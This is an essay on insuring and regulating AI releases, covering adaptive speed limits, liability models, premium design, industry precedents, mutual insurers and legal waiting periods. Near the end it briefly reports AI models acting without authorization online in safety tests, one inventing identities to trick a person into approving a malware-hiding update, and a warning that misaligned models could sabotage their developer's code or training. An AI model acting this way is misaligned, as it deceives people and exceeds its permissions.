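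In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) combine both kinds of learning. They study a developer that knows more than the regulator and doesn't bear all the harm. They prove that an adaptive speed limit gives society the best guaranteed result when the regulator doesn't know how the developer learns or exactly what it stands to gain. Under such a limit, the regulator might allow 1 million users this month and 5 million next month, and adjust the later caps as evidence comes in. Slower growth also leaves more time for safety research and new laws, which they add to the model as a chance that a dangerous technology becomes safe.

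An insurer could write a similar limit into a policy, covering the first million users and extending the cover after a review. Unlike with a per-user premium, the developer would pay nothing extra for adding users up to that limit. But Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that a developer can never reduce the scale of its technology, which makes early caution more valuable than it would be for a model the developer can withdraw.

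Guerreiro and his colleagues also recommend two stages. The regulator either allows a full release or requires a trial with a limited group, and after the trial it decides whether the developer may release the model more widely. They find that a tax on harm generally wouldn't produce the right amount of testing if developers were more optimistic than everyone else and the regulator couldn't tell how optimistic they were. An optimistic developer expects little harm and therefore little tax. An insurance premium would partly avoid this problem, because the developer pays it before any harm occurs, at a rate based on the insurer's estimate of the risk. But a developer that was sure its model was safe would see little point in a trial unless a good result lowered the premium.

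A company that faces liability may still launch too soon. In *Regulation with Experimentation*, Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2018) compare testing before launch with learning afterwards, for a product that may also benefit people who don't pay for it. In their model, a liability charge that leads the company to withdraw a bad product at the right time makes it bear only part of the harm from a bad product, and it collects only part of the benefit of a good one. The company therefore undervalues the information from testing and may either abandon or launch the product too early.

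### How liability changes the launch date

Dawid and Muehlheusser (2020), in *Smart Products*, find instead that liability can delay a launch too much, in a model of self-driving cars based on figures from the American car market. A company with no rivals develops the cars and decides each year how much to spend on safety. It launches them once they are safe enough for some customers to pay a price that covers its costs. Ordinary cars have 7.4 accidents per 100 cars a year, and each accident causes about $39,000 of damage.

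Dawid and Muehlheusser vary the share of accident damage that the company must pay even if it was careful. The table combines their results with those in an earlier version, *Smart products* (2019), which also tests a legal limit on the accident rate.

| Rule | Accidents per 100 cars a year at launch | Launch |
|---|---|---|
| Company pays no damage | 12 | Before year 3 |
| Company pays 16 percent | 10 | Year 4 |
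| Company pays 29 percent | 9 | Year 7.3 |
| Company pays more than 29 percent | – | Never |
| Company pays no damage, but the law allows at most 10 accidents | 10 | Year 3 |

The figure of 9 accidents comes from putting a 29 percent share into their formula for the launch.

More liability makes a company's first cars safer, but the company also sells fewer cars and sells them later, so it has less reason to invest in safety in the early years. For about eight years, its technology is safest if it pays for none of the damage. It is safest under the 29 percent rule only after 20 years. At year 7.3, the heavily liable company would just be launching its cars, while a company with no liability would already be selling safer ones.

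If the model uses a negligence rule instead, the company pays for all the damage when its cars fall short of a safety standard and nothing when they meet it. It therefore invests faster to reach the standard. The best standard is about 8.5 accidents per 100 cars, which is still more than ordinary cars have, because an earlier launch brings forward the benefits of the better cars that follow. But once its cars meet the standard, the company has no reason under the rule to do more, so in the long run they are no safer than they would be with no liability.

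These results don't carry over directly to AI models. The company in the example has no competitors, so it charges high prices and already sells fewer cars than would be best for society. A rule that cuts sales further is therefore worse for society than it would be in a competitive market. The company improves its cars by spending money, and learns nothing from accidents on the road. Each car also stays as safe as it was when sold, whereas the developer of a hosted model can fix it for every user at once.

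The finding that the company gives up above a 29 percent share also depends on its development costs, which Dawid and Muehlheusser chose so that there would be such a threshold. If safety research were cheap enough, the company would launch even at a 100 percent share. The useful result for AI is that liability can push the launch date, the safety of the first version and the speed of later improvement in different directions.

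### GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview

OpenAI made an early attempt at staged release with GPT-2, a model that writes text. In February 2019 it published a small version and held back the largest, fearing that people would use the largest to mass-produce misleading articles. It published bigger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. Two recent graduates of Brown University had already published their own copy of the full model in August.

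OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay may have worked, or few people may have misused the model anyway. Since OpenAI was publishing the weights, it couldn't have withdrawn any version if it had found stronger evidence of misuse.

Anthropic had more specific reasons to hold back Claude Mythos Preview. When Anthropic (2026) announced the restricted release on April 7, the model had found thousands of serious flaws in software. Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and others joined Project Glasswing, a program to repair important software before attackers had similar tools. More than 40 organizations had access, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026), and by June the number had grown to about 150, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model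 publicly, while keeping Mythos restricted* (2026).

Anthropic put Fable 5, a model of this class, on general sale on June 9, only nine weeks after the announcement. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), safeguards pass requests on some topics, such as certain kinds of hacking, to a less capable model. The safeguards act in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average, though they sometimes catch harmless requests.

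The version with fewer safeguards stayed restricted for much longer. In September it was still available only through "trusted access programs", according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026). On November 30, Anthropic was offering the latest version to verified security teams in the American public sector, according to its *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026). Anthropic had held back most of the model's abilities for about two months after the first announcement, but was still restricting the most dangerous ones after almost eight.

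In that time, the partners found flaws faster than anyone could repair them. At the April announcement, 99 percent of the flaws the model had found were still unfixed, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. The fixed ones included a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that could have let attackers crash servers. By May 22, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious or critical flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the limit was now how quickly people could verify, report and repair flaws. Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it planned to shift its support toward that work.

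Glasswing is better evidence that delaying a release gives time for repairs than that it reveals an AI model's own faults. Guerreiro and his colleagues cite it as a real example of the limited trials in their model, which are meant to show a technology's risks before wider release. But Anthropic already knew the main danger in April, and the partners spent much of their effort on flaws in other people's software.

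To work out how much harm the delay prevented, researchers would need to know how many flaws the partners repaired before attackers could find them with another model. Suppose defenders know of 10,000 flaws and can repair 1,000 a month. They will have 7,000 left to repair if attackers get an equally capable model after three months, and none if it takes attackers ten months to get one.

It is less clear when a rival first matched Mythos Preview than when one first matched GPT-2. OpenAI had GPT-5.6 by June 26, less than three months after Anthropic's announcement. The US government's request for a limited preview suggests that officials saw a similar danger, but it doesn't prove that GPT-5.6 was as good at finding flaws. GPT-5.6 went on general sale two weeks later with OpenAI's safeguards. If those safeguards stopped most attackers from misusing it, defenders may have had more than three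 months before most attackers could use a comparable model.

### Charging more for a new model

A premium per user-month charges for some of the extra exposure in a fast launch. In the example where discovery takes three months, a developer with 100 million users accumulates 300 million user-months before anyone finds the flaw, so it pays a hundred times as much for that period as a developer with one million users. But the premium charges the same for a user-month in the model's first week as for one in its second year, when people have had time to find most of its faults.

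The annual audit comes too late to correct this. If the developer told its insurer to expect 1 million users and launched to 100 million, the insurer would charge for the extra users after the audit, but that might be a year after the launch, when it could no longer ask for a trial first.

An insurer could instead charge a rate that falls with the model's age. Suppose a new model has a 20 percent chance of having a serious flaw, which would cost 10 cents per user-month and take three months to find on average. The fair rate at launch is 20 percent of 10 cents, or 2 cents per user-month. As long as nobody finds a flaw, the probability that there is one falls by the same formula as in Acemoglu and Lensman's example, with three months in place of 20 years.

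| Age of the model | Chance of an undiscovered flaw | Rate per user-month |
|---|---|---|
| At launch | 20% | 2 cents |
| 3 months | 8.4% | 0.84 cents |
| 6 months | 3.3% | 0.33 cents |
| 12 months | 0.5% | 0.05 cents |

The falling rate rewards slower release. Suppose one developer gives its model to 100 million people on the first day, while another has 1 million users for three months and then 100 million for the rest of the year. If no flaw turns up in either model, an insurer using the falling rate collects $9.1 million from the two together, the same total as it would at a constant rate of 0.43 cents.

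| Release | Premium at a constant rate | Premium at a falling rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million users from the first day | $5.2 million | $6.6 million |
| 1 million for three months, then 100 million | $3.9 million | $2.5 million |

Starting small saves $1.3 million with the constant rate and about $4 million with the falling one. Whether that would change the developer's plans depends on how much three months of sales are worth to it.

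The falling rate is justified only if flaws emerge with time, regardless of how many people use the model. A developer could open its model to a hundred people, wait three months and then launch to everyone at less than half the original rate. If a flaw takes 10 million user-months to find, the insurer will have learned almost nothing from the trial's 300. The insurer could avoid this by lowering the rate only after both three months and 10 million user-months had passed without a serious problem.

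Acemoglu and Lensman derive a tax on use that changes for similar reasons. Growing confidence in the technology lowers the tax, while the technology's growing power to do damage raises it. In their example with 2.6 percent annual improvement, the tax at first falls by about 1.4 percent a year. If a disaster took 50 years to appear on average instead of 20, the tax would at first rise by 1 percent a year, because the technology would become more dangerous faster than people learned about it.

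An AI model may stay the same for months, but developers keep replacing their models. If every new model had a fresh 20 percent chance of a serious flaw, a developer that replaced its model every six weeks, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.4, would never pay less than about 1.3 cents per user-month for insurance. That price would be fair if the old model's record didn't help predict whether the new one had a serious flaw. If the new version were only slightly different, the insurer should give it credit for the old one's record, and would have to decide how much.

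The insurer would also need to treat repairs differently from new abilities. If every change to a model brought back the launch rate, a developer would have a reason to delay fixing a security hole. But if updates never brought it back, a developer could avoid the launch rate by releasing a much more powerful model as an update.

It's unclear whether any insurer changes its price mid-policy when a customer moves to a new model version. Vouch, Hartford and Hiscox don't assess the model for their standard policies, so a new version alone wouldn't affect the price. Klaimee tests an agent before setting a price, and could repeat the tests for each version. Car insurers already change the premium when a customer switches cars mid-policy, but the customer usually tells them about the new car. A company that builds its product on another developer's model may not know that the model has changed.

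## Whether an insurer can reward a developer for holding back

An insurer can reward a developer only by cutting the developer's premium, and insurers would rather not cover many AI risks. More than 60 American property and casualty insurers applied in 2026 to exclude AI from their policies, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. By April, state regulators had approved more than 80 percent of such requests.

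The Insurance Services Office's standard exclusion for generative AI in general liability policies took effect on January 1, and by July the Office was drafting another for AI agents. The insurer W. R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a plaintiff could void the cover just by alleging AI was involved. Some insurers may never use these exclusions. AIG secured the right to exclude generative AI but said it had no current plans to do so.

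Exclusions may slow the spread of AI, because a business that can't insure its chatbot may decide not to use one. CSIS worries that they could slow it a great deal. But an exclusion can't reward a developer for holding back, because it applies equally whether the developer spent months testing the model on a small group or released it to everyone overnight.

### What AI companies can buy

Specialist insurers sell some of the cover that others exclude. Armilla offers up to $25 million per customer for AI that underperforms or makes things up, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, where Trout works, offers up to $50 million. Munich Re agrees on an error rate with the customer and pays if the AI exceeds it.

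The largest developers need far more than this. OpenAI had reportedly bought up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks by October 2025. Kevin Kalinich of Aon, the broker that arranged it, said insurers couldn't yet provide enough cover for the companies that build the leading models. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly considered setting up captives, which are insurance companies they would own. A captive could give its owner a discount for delaying a launch, but that would only move money within the company unless the captive passed some of the risk to outside insurers.

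Anthropic gave investors more detail in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26 before a planned public share sale. *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026) reports its warning that its insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that its insurance also didn't fully pay for a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. That case was about pirated books, so releasing Claude more slowly wouldn't have prevented it. OpenAI had filed confidentially for its own share sale in June, according to *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* (CBS News, 2026).

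Anthropic can pay for most insurable losses itself. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz puts the company's money on hand at $131 billion, more than 400 times OpenAI's reported insurance cover. A company that insures only a small fraction of what it could owe would gain little from even a generous discount on that insurance.

### The price of a month's delay

Suppose a new model would earn $10 million a day until its replacement arrives in a year, and the developer pays an illustrative premium of $2 per $1,000 of revenue. If the developer launches 30 days late, it gives up $300 million in revenue and saves $0.6 million in premium. Even if it also saves 70 percent of that revenue by not running the model for those 30 days, it loses $90 million, 150 times what it saves on insurance.

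A constant rate, however high, can't persuade a developer to skip only the first month. For the premium saved to equal $90 million, the rate would have to be $300 per $1,000 of revenue. That would take all the developer's profit on every other day too, so the developer wouldn't launch at all.

The insurer could instead lower the rate after the delay if the developer used the time to make the model safer. But even if the insurer covered the model free for the remaining 335 days, the developer would save the year's premium of $7.3 million, including the first month's, and would still be more than $80 million worse off for having waited.

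This doesn't show that the premium is too low, which would be true only if the expected harm were more than $2 per $1,000 of revenue. If the expected harm equals the premium, a month of use does $0.6 million of expected harm, and a delay costing $90 million would be a waste.

It could be much larger. Say the model has a 1 percent chance of causing a $10 billion disaster, and 30 days of testing would remove that risk. The delay now prevents $100 million of expected harm, so it's worth the $90 million. But if the developer has $300 million of cover, its insurer expects to pay only $3 million in claims. Removing the risk would also save the insurer about $15 million in capital costs, at the 5 percent rate used in the earlier example of a shared flaw. The insurer could therefore offer a discount of up to $18 million, which is less than two days of the model's revenue.

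The developer might still wait, because it would have to pay the other $9.7 billion itself if the law held it liable and it had the money. A strictly liable company with $131 billion would have a good reason to wait, and the insurance discount would add little to that reason.

### The race for market share

A developer that launches a month after its rival may lose customers it never wins back, and that may cost it more than the month's lost sales. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes an industry racing for customers in a market that investors expect to be enormous. By Trout's figures, investors in 2025 valued OpenAI at about 75 times its latest annual revenue and xAI at about 800 times. A premium based on this year's revenue does not account for the future sales a developer could lose by waiting.

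Trout doesn't think competition discourages all safety work. Companies have good commercial reasons to stop chatbots from making things up, because customers dislike it. But preventing a rare catastrophe doesn't reliably win customers, and the managers of a start-up that is quickly spending its investors' money may expect falling behind to put it out of business long before a disaster does.

As evidence, he cites news reports of developers rushing their tests for dangerous abilities or running them only after release, and a survey in which 70 percent of machine learning experts thought safety research should have higher priority. Neither proves that competition is to blame, since the survey measures opinion and a company can rush its tests because it planned badly.

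Anthropic's statements to investors fit his account better. The company warned that delaying, restricting or withholding a model could hurt its competitive position and customer relationships, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that Anthropic will let outside evaluators in but won't otherwise slow down unless the whole industry does.

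Developers sometimes hold back for reasons that have nothing to do with insurance. Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview on its own initiative. It also delayed training its next model in November, according to *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?* (Sellers, 2026). In such cases, an insurer that offered a discount for holding back would be paying developers for something they were going to do anyway.

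### Charges and discounts

A charge per call rewards a developer for holding back without anyone having to work out what it would have done otherwise. In the worked example, the strictly liable developer pays $2 million per billion calls, so it pays $4 million less if it handles 8 billion calls instead of 10 billion.

An insurer that gives a discount for restraint has to estimate what the developer would have done without the discount. Suppose the insurer charges a flat $20 million and returns $2 million for every billion calls by which the developer falls short of the plan it submitted. The developer stops at 8 billion calls whatever plan it submits, because each further billion would lose it $2 million of the discount, but it gets more money back if it submits a larger plan.

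| Planned calls (billions) | Actual calls (billions) | Discount | Premium after discount | Expected claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 12 | 8 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
| 15 | 8 | 14 | 6 | 16 |

Money is in millions of dollars.

The insurer can protect itself by basing the up-front premium on the plan as well. A developer that claims it will handle 15 billion calls then pays $30 million and gets $14 million back, for a net $16 million, the same as if it had reported its plan honestly. But this is just a per-call premium with a year-end audit.

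An insurer has no equivalent method for a delay. A developer that launches in June can say it was ready in May, and it pays nothing extra for having been ready. It may in fact have been waiting for computer chips or for a better moment to announce the product. Even an honest developer may not be sure when it would otherwise have launched.

An insurer that sets rates by release stage doesn't need to know a developer's original plans, because it decides in advance what earns the lower rate. For example, it could offer a cheaper policy for the public launch of any model that had been available to 1,000 outside organizations for three months and passed a review. The insurer can check the dates and the number of organizations.

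An insurer that offers a discount for previews would still pay for some that would have happened anyway. If four developers in five already run such previews and all five get $1 million off their premiums, the insurer gives up $5 million to change the behavior of one. The insurer gains only if the extra preview saves it more than $5 million in claims.

### Rockets, reactors and vaccines

American law already attaches a liability charge to each unit of some dangerous activities.

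| Activity | Charge | Who pays | What happened to the activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial rocket launches | Insurance for the largest plausible loss, up to $500 million for harm to outsiders | The launch company | Licensed launches rose from a handful a year in the early 2010s to well over 100 in 2024 |
| Nuclear reactors | Up to about $158 million per reactor after an accident that exceeds the site's $500 million of insurance | The owners of every large reactor, whoever had the accident | Reactors ran at under 60 percent of capacity around 1980 and run at about 90 percent now |
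| Childhood vaccines | 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents | The manufacturer, which can add it to the price | About nine in ten toddlers still get the measles vaccine |

None of these figures isolates the effect of the charge, because other factors also affected growth. Reuse made rockets cheaper, reactors became more reliable, and schools require vaccines. Congress also designed all three schemes to keep an industry going, and the government may cover launch damage above the company's insurance. The charges weren't meant to make anyone hold back, so the growth of these activities doesn't prove that a larger charge would fail to do so.

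Rocket launch insurance is the closest precedent for charging AI developers for each release. The Federal Aviation Administration estimates how much damage a flight could plausibly do, and a company needs less cover if its rocket is safer or flies over emptier areas. An insurer could likewise sell a developer separate cover for each new model. But most of a rocket's danger to people on the ground is over within minutes, while a model's danger to outsiders mostly begins when it is released and depends on how much people use it.

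A fee per release would also encourage fewer, bigger releases. At $5 million a release, a developer that updated its model eight times a year would pay $40 million. It could save $20 million by combining the updates into four releases, but each new model would then be a larger step up from the last, which may be more dangerous.

The charge on reactors is a retrospective premium, which owners pay after a loss under a rule set in advance. It comes from the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which Congress has extended to 2065. No accident has triggered it. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, insurers paid about $71 million, well within the first layer of cover.

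Suppose each of 95 reactors has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that triggers the full charge. Each reactor's owner would then pay an average of about $1.5 million a year, but only about $16,000 of that would come from accidents at the reactor itself. The charge therefore gives owners far more reason to worry about one another's reactors than about their own. The charge also doesn't rise when a reactor produces more electricity.

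A similar scheme for AI would have fewer members, so each would pay more of the cost of its own accidents. If five developers like the one in the worked example shared all losses equally, one that handled another billion calls would add $2 million of expected harm but pay only $0.4 million of it, so it would stop expanding at 9.6 billion calls. If they instead divided losses in proportion to the calls each handled, a developer's share would grow as it expanded. It would then pay the full $2 million and stop at 8 billion.

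Dividing losses among developers in proportion to use would thus charge for scale without anyone having to estimate the harm in advance. It wouldn't reward a safer model, though, because a careful developer would pay as much per call as a careless one. CSIS also points out that a nuclear accident happens at one known site, while one flaw in a model can cause losses at thousands of businesses at once. Courts and insurers might take years to work out how much the developers owed.

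The vaccine tax is the simplest of the three. The money goes into a federal fund that compensates people for vaccine injuries without requiring them to prove that anyone was careless. A similar tax of 0.2 cents per AI call would come to $2 million per billion calls. The developer would owe it even under a negligence rule, where a careful developer's fair insurance premium is zero.

Its weakness is that politicians have to set the rate. When the vaccine tax began in 1988, the rates varied from 6 cents for one vaccine to $4.56 for another, partly to reflect the risk of injury. In 1997 Congress replaced them with a flat 75 cents for each disease a vaccine prevents. A flat tax on AI calls would likewise ignore differences in risk between them.

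### Rivals, insurers and models kept in-house

When one developer holds back, its customers may go elsewhere. In the worked example, if a premium leads a developer to handle 2 billion fewer calls, that prevents $4 million of harm. But if a rival picks up 60 percent of those calls, total harm falls by only $1.6 million when the rival's model is equally dangerous, and rises by $0.8 million when it's twice as dangerous.

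A voluntary discount from one insurer doesn't solve this, but a charge that every developer pays largely does, because the rival has to raise its prices too. Even a compulsory charge doesn't apply to developers in countries that don't impose it, or to people running open-weight models on their own computers.

Insurers also earn more when their customers grow. An insurer that adds a 10 percent profit to a rate of $2 million per billion calls makes $1.6 million at 8 billion calls and $2 million at 10 billion, so it has no reason to want the developer to stop at 8 billion. This does no harm as long as the rate is right, because the developer then has its own reason to stop.

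Insurers may well set the wrong rate in the early years. Trout expects them to charge high premiums for unfamiliar risks at first, other things being equal. But he warns that in a competitive market they may charge too little, to win customers and to collect claims data before their rivals do. If so, insurance would be cheapest relative to the risk just when developers were releasing models that nobody understood very well.

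The hardest objection to answer concerns models that a developer keeps for itself. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic told investors its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research. Anthropic also warned that misaligned models could introduce flaws into its systems or into the training of future models.

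Models can also harm outsiders before release. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI and Anthropic models had acted without authorization on the live internet in 10 of 122 safety-test runs. In one run, according to CSIS, a model invented identities to trick a person into approving a software update that hid malware.

A discount for not releasing a model could therefore go to a developer that was using its most dangerous model internally around the clock. Even if the insurer counted internal calls, it's unclear whether it should charge the same for them as for customers' calls. A company can watch its own staff more closely than the public, but it may also run models with the safeguards switched off, as OpenAI did in the test that led to the Hugging Face breach.

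Holding a model back can make it harder to insure, because insurers can't examine a model that only a few partners can use. An analysis by the insurance broker Gallagher Re, cited by CSIS, found that restricted releases leave insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk". A cautious insurer might charge more for a model in a small preview than for one that millions of people had used for a year. To be rewarded for a restricted release, a developer would have to let the insurer's experts examine the model.

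### A compulsory mutual insurer

Trout doesn't expect the market to produce the right kind of insurance on its own. He wants governments to require the leading developers to insure against catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. Ideally, a single specialized mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, would cover all of these developers. He would ban pure captives, so a developer couldn't meet the requirement by insuring itself.

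With much larger cover, an insurer could have reason to pay a developer to delay a release. The model in the earlier example has a 1 percent chance of causing a $10 billion disaster. If its developer were strictly liable and insured for the full $10 billion, the insurer's expected payout would be $100 million. The insurer could offer the developer up to that amount for 30 days of testing that removed the risk, which would be enough to cover the $90 million cost of the delay. A policy of this size would be within Trout's $20 billion limit for commercial cover.

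The insurer would still have to know that the testing had worked. Trout's model for this is American Nuclear Insurers, an investor-owned insurer (not a mutual) that employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and uses the results to set premiums. He also thinks a single insurer covering all developers would find it worthwhile to pay for safety research. Much of the benefit of one developer's research goes to its competitors, but the insurer gains whenever any developer has fewer accidents.

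The law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff are much less hopeful. They studied insurance against cyberattacks and concluded in 2025 that it had largely failed to make companies more secure. As CSIS summarizes their work, insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, set few requirements for their customers, and didn't consistently enforce them. Insurers also routinely reimbursed ransoms, which may have helped finance further attacks. Schwarcz and Wolff want regulators to make companies report AI incidents in a standard form, rather than wait for insurers to collect the data.

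Trout's design would remove one of these causes, because a monopoly doesn't have to compete on price. He also distinguishes large risks from small ones. In the research he cites on pollution insurance, cover for frequent, minor pollution sometimes made firms less careful, while cover for catastrophic leaks and spills tended to reduce harm. However, leaking tanks are easier to inspect than AI models, and Trout acknowledges that insurers struggle with criminal misuse and fast-changing technology, both of which AI involves.

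A mutual insurer owned by rival developers might also have mixed motives about restraint. If five developers share losses equally, the other four pay 80 percent of the cost when one launches too soon, so they have a good reason to ask it to wait. But they also gain customers while it waits, so they might ask even when its model is safe. Or all five might agree not to challenge each other's launches. The mutual would need its own engineers with the authority to judge a launch, and its members would have to show those engineers secrets that they hide from each other.

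Schwarcz and Wolff's proposal is compatible with Trout's. A mutual could set better rates with the incident reports that Schwarcz and Wolff want, and the reports would be useful even without a mutual.

### A waiting period set by law

Governments could also tell developers to wait. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law for the leading developers. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. A developer that built a much stronger model would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

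That wait applies to a developer's internal use of a model, so it addresses a danger that a premium based on sales misses entirely. It wouldn't by itself limit how many customers the developer served or how soon.

An insurer would find it very hard to achieve the same delay with a discount. The discount would have to be worth more to the developer than 60 days of faster research. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic claims that its business will lose to its rivals unless AI increasingly improves AI, and a company that believes this won't give up two months for a few million dollars. A law doesn't have to compensate the developer for the delay, and it also makes rivals in the same country wait.

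Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) compares setting a fixed limit with charging a price. When a regulator doesn't know what it costs companies to hold back, a limit works better if harm climbs steeply beyond some point, and a price works better if each additional unit does about the same harm. By that reasoning, a charge per call suits the ordinary mistakes of a chatbot that millions of people use, while a waiting period suits the first weeks of a model that might do something nobody has seen before.

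A waiting period required by law is the same length for a harmless model as for a dangerous one. Developers might also avoid it by building several slightly stronger models instead of one much stronger one.

A similar wait before public release would give insurers the baseline they lack. If the law required 60 days and a developer waited 120, the insurer could see the extra 60. The waiting period would have to start at an event outsiders could check, such as the first safety test by an independent evaluator. Otherwise, a developer could get the discount by declaring its model finished two months before it was.
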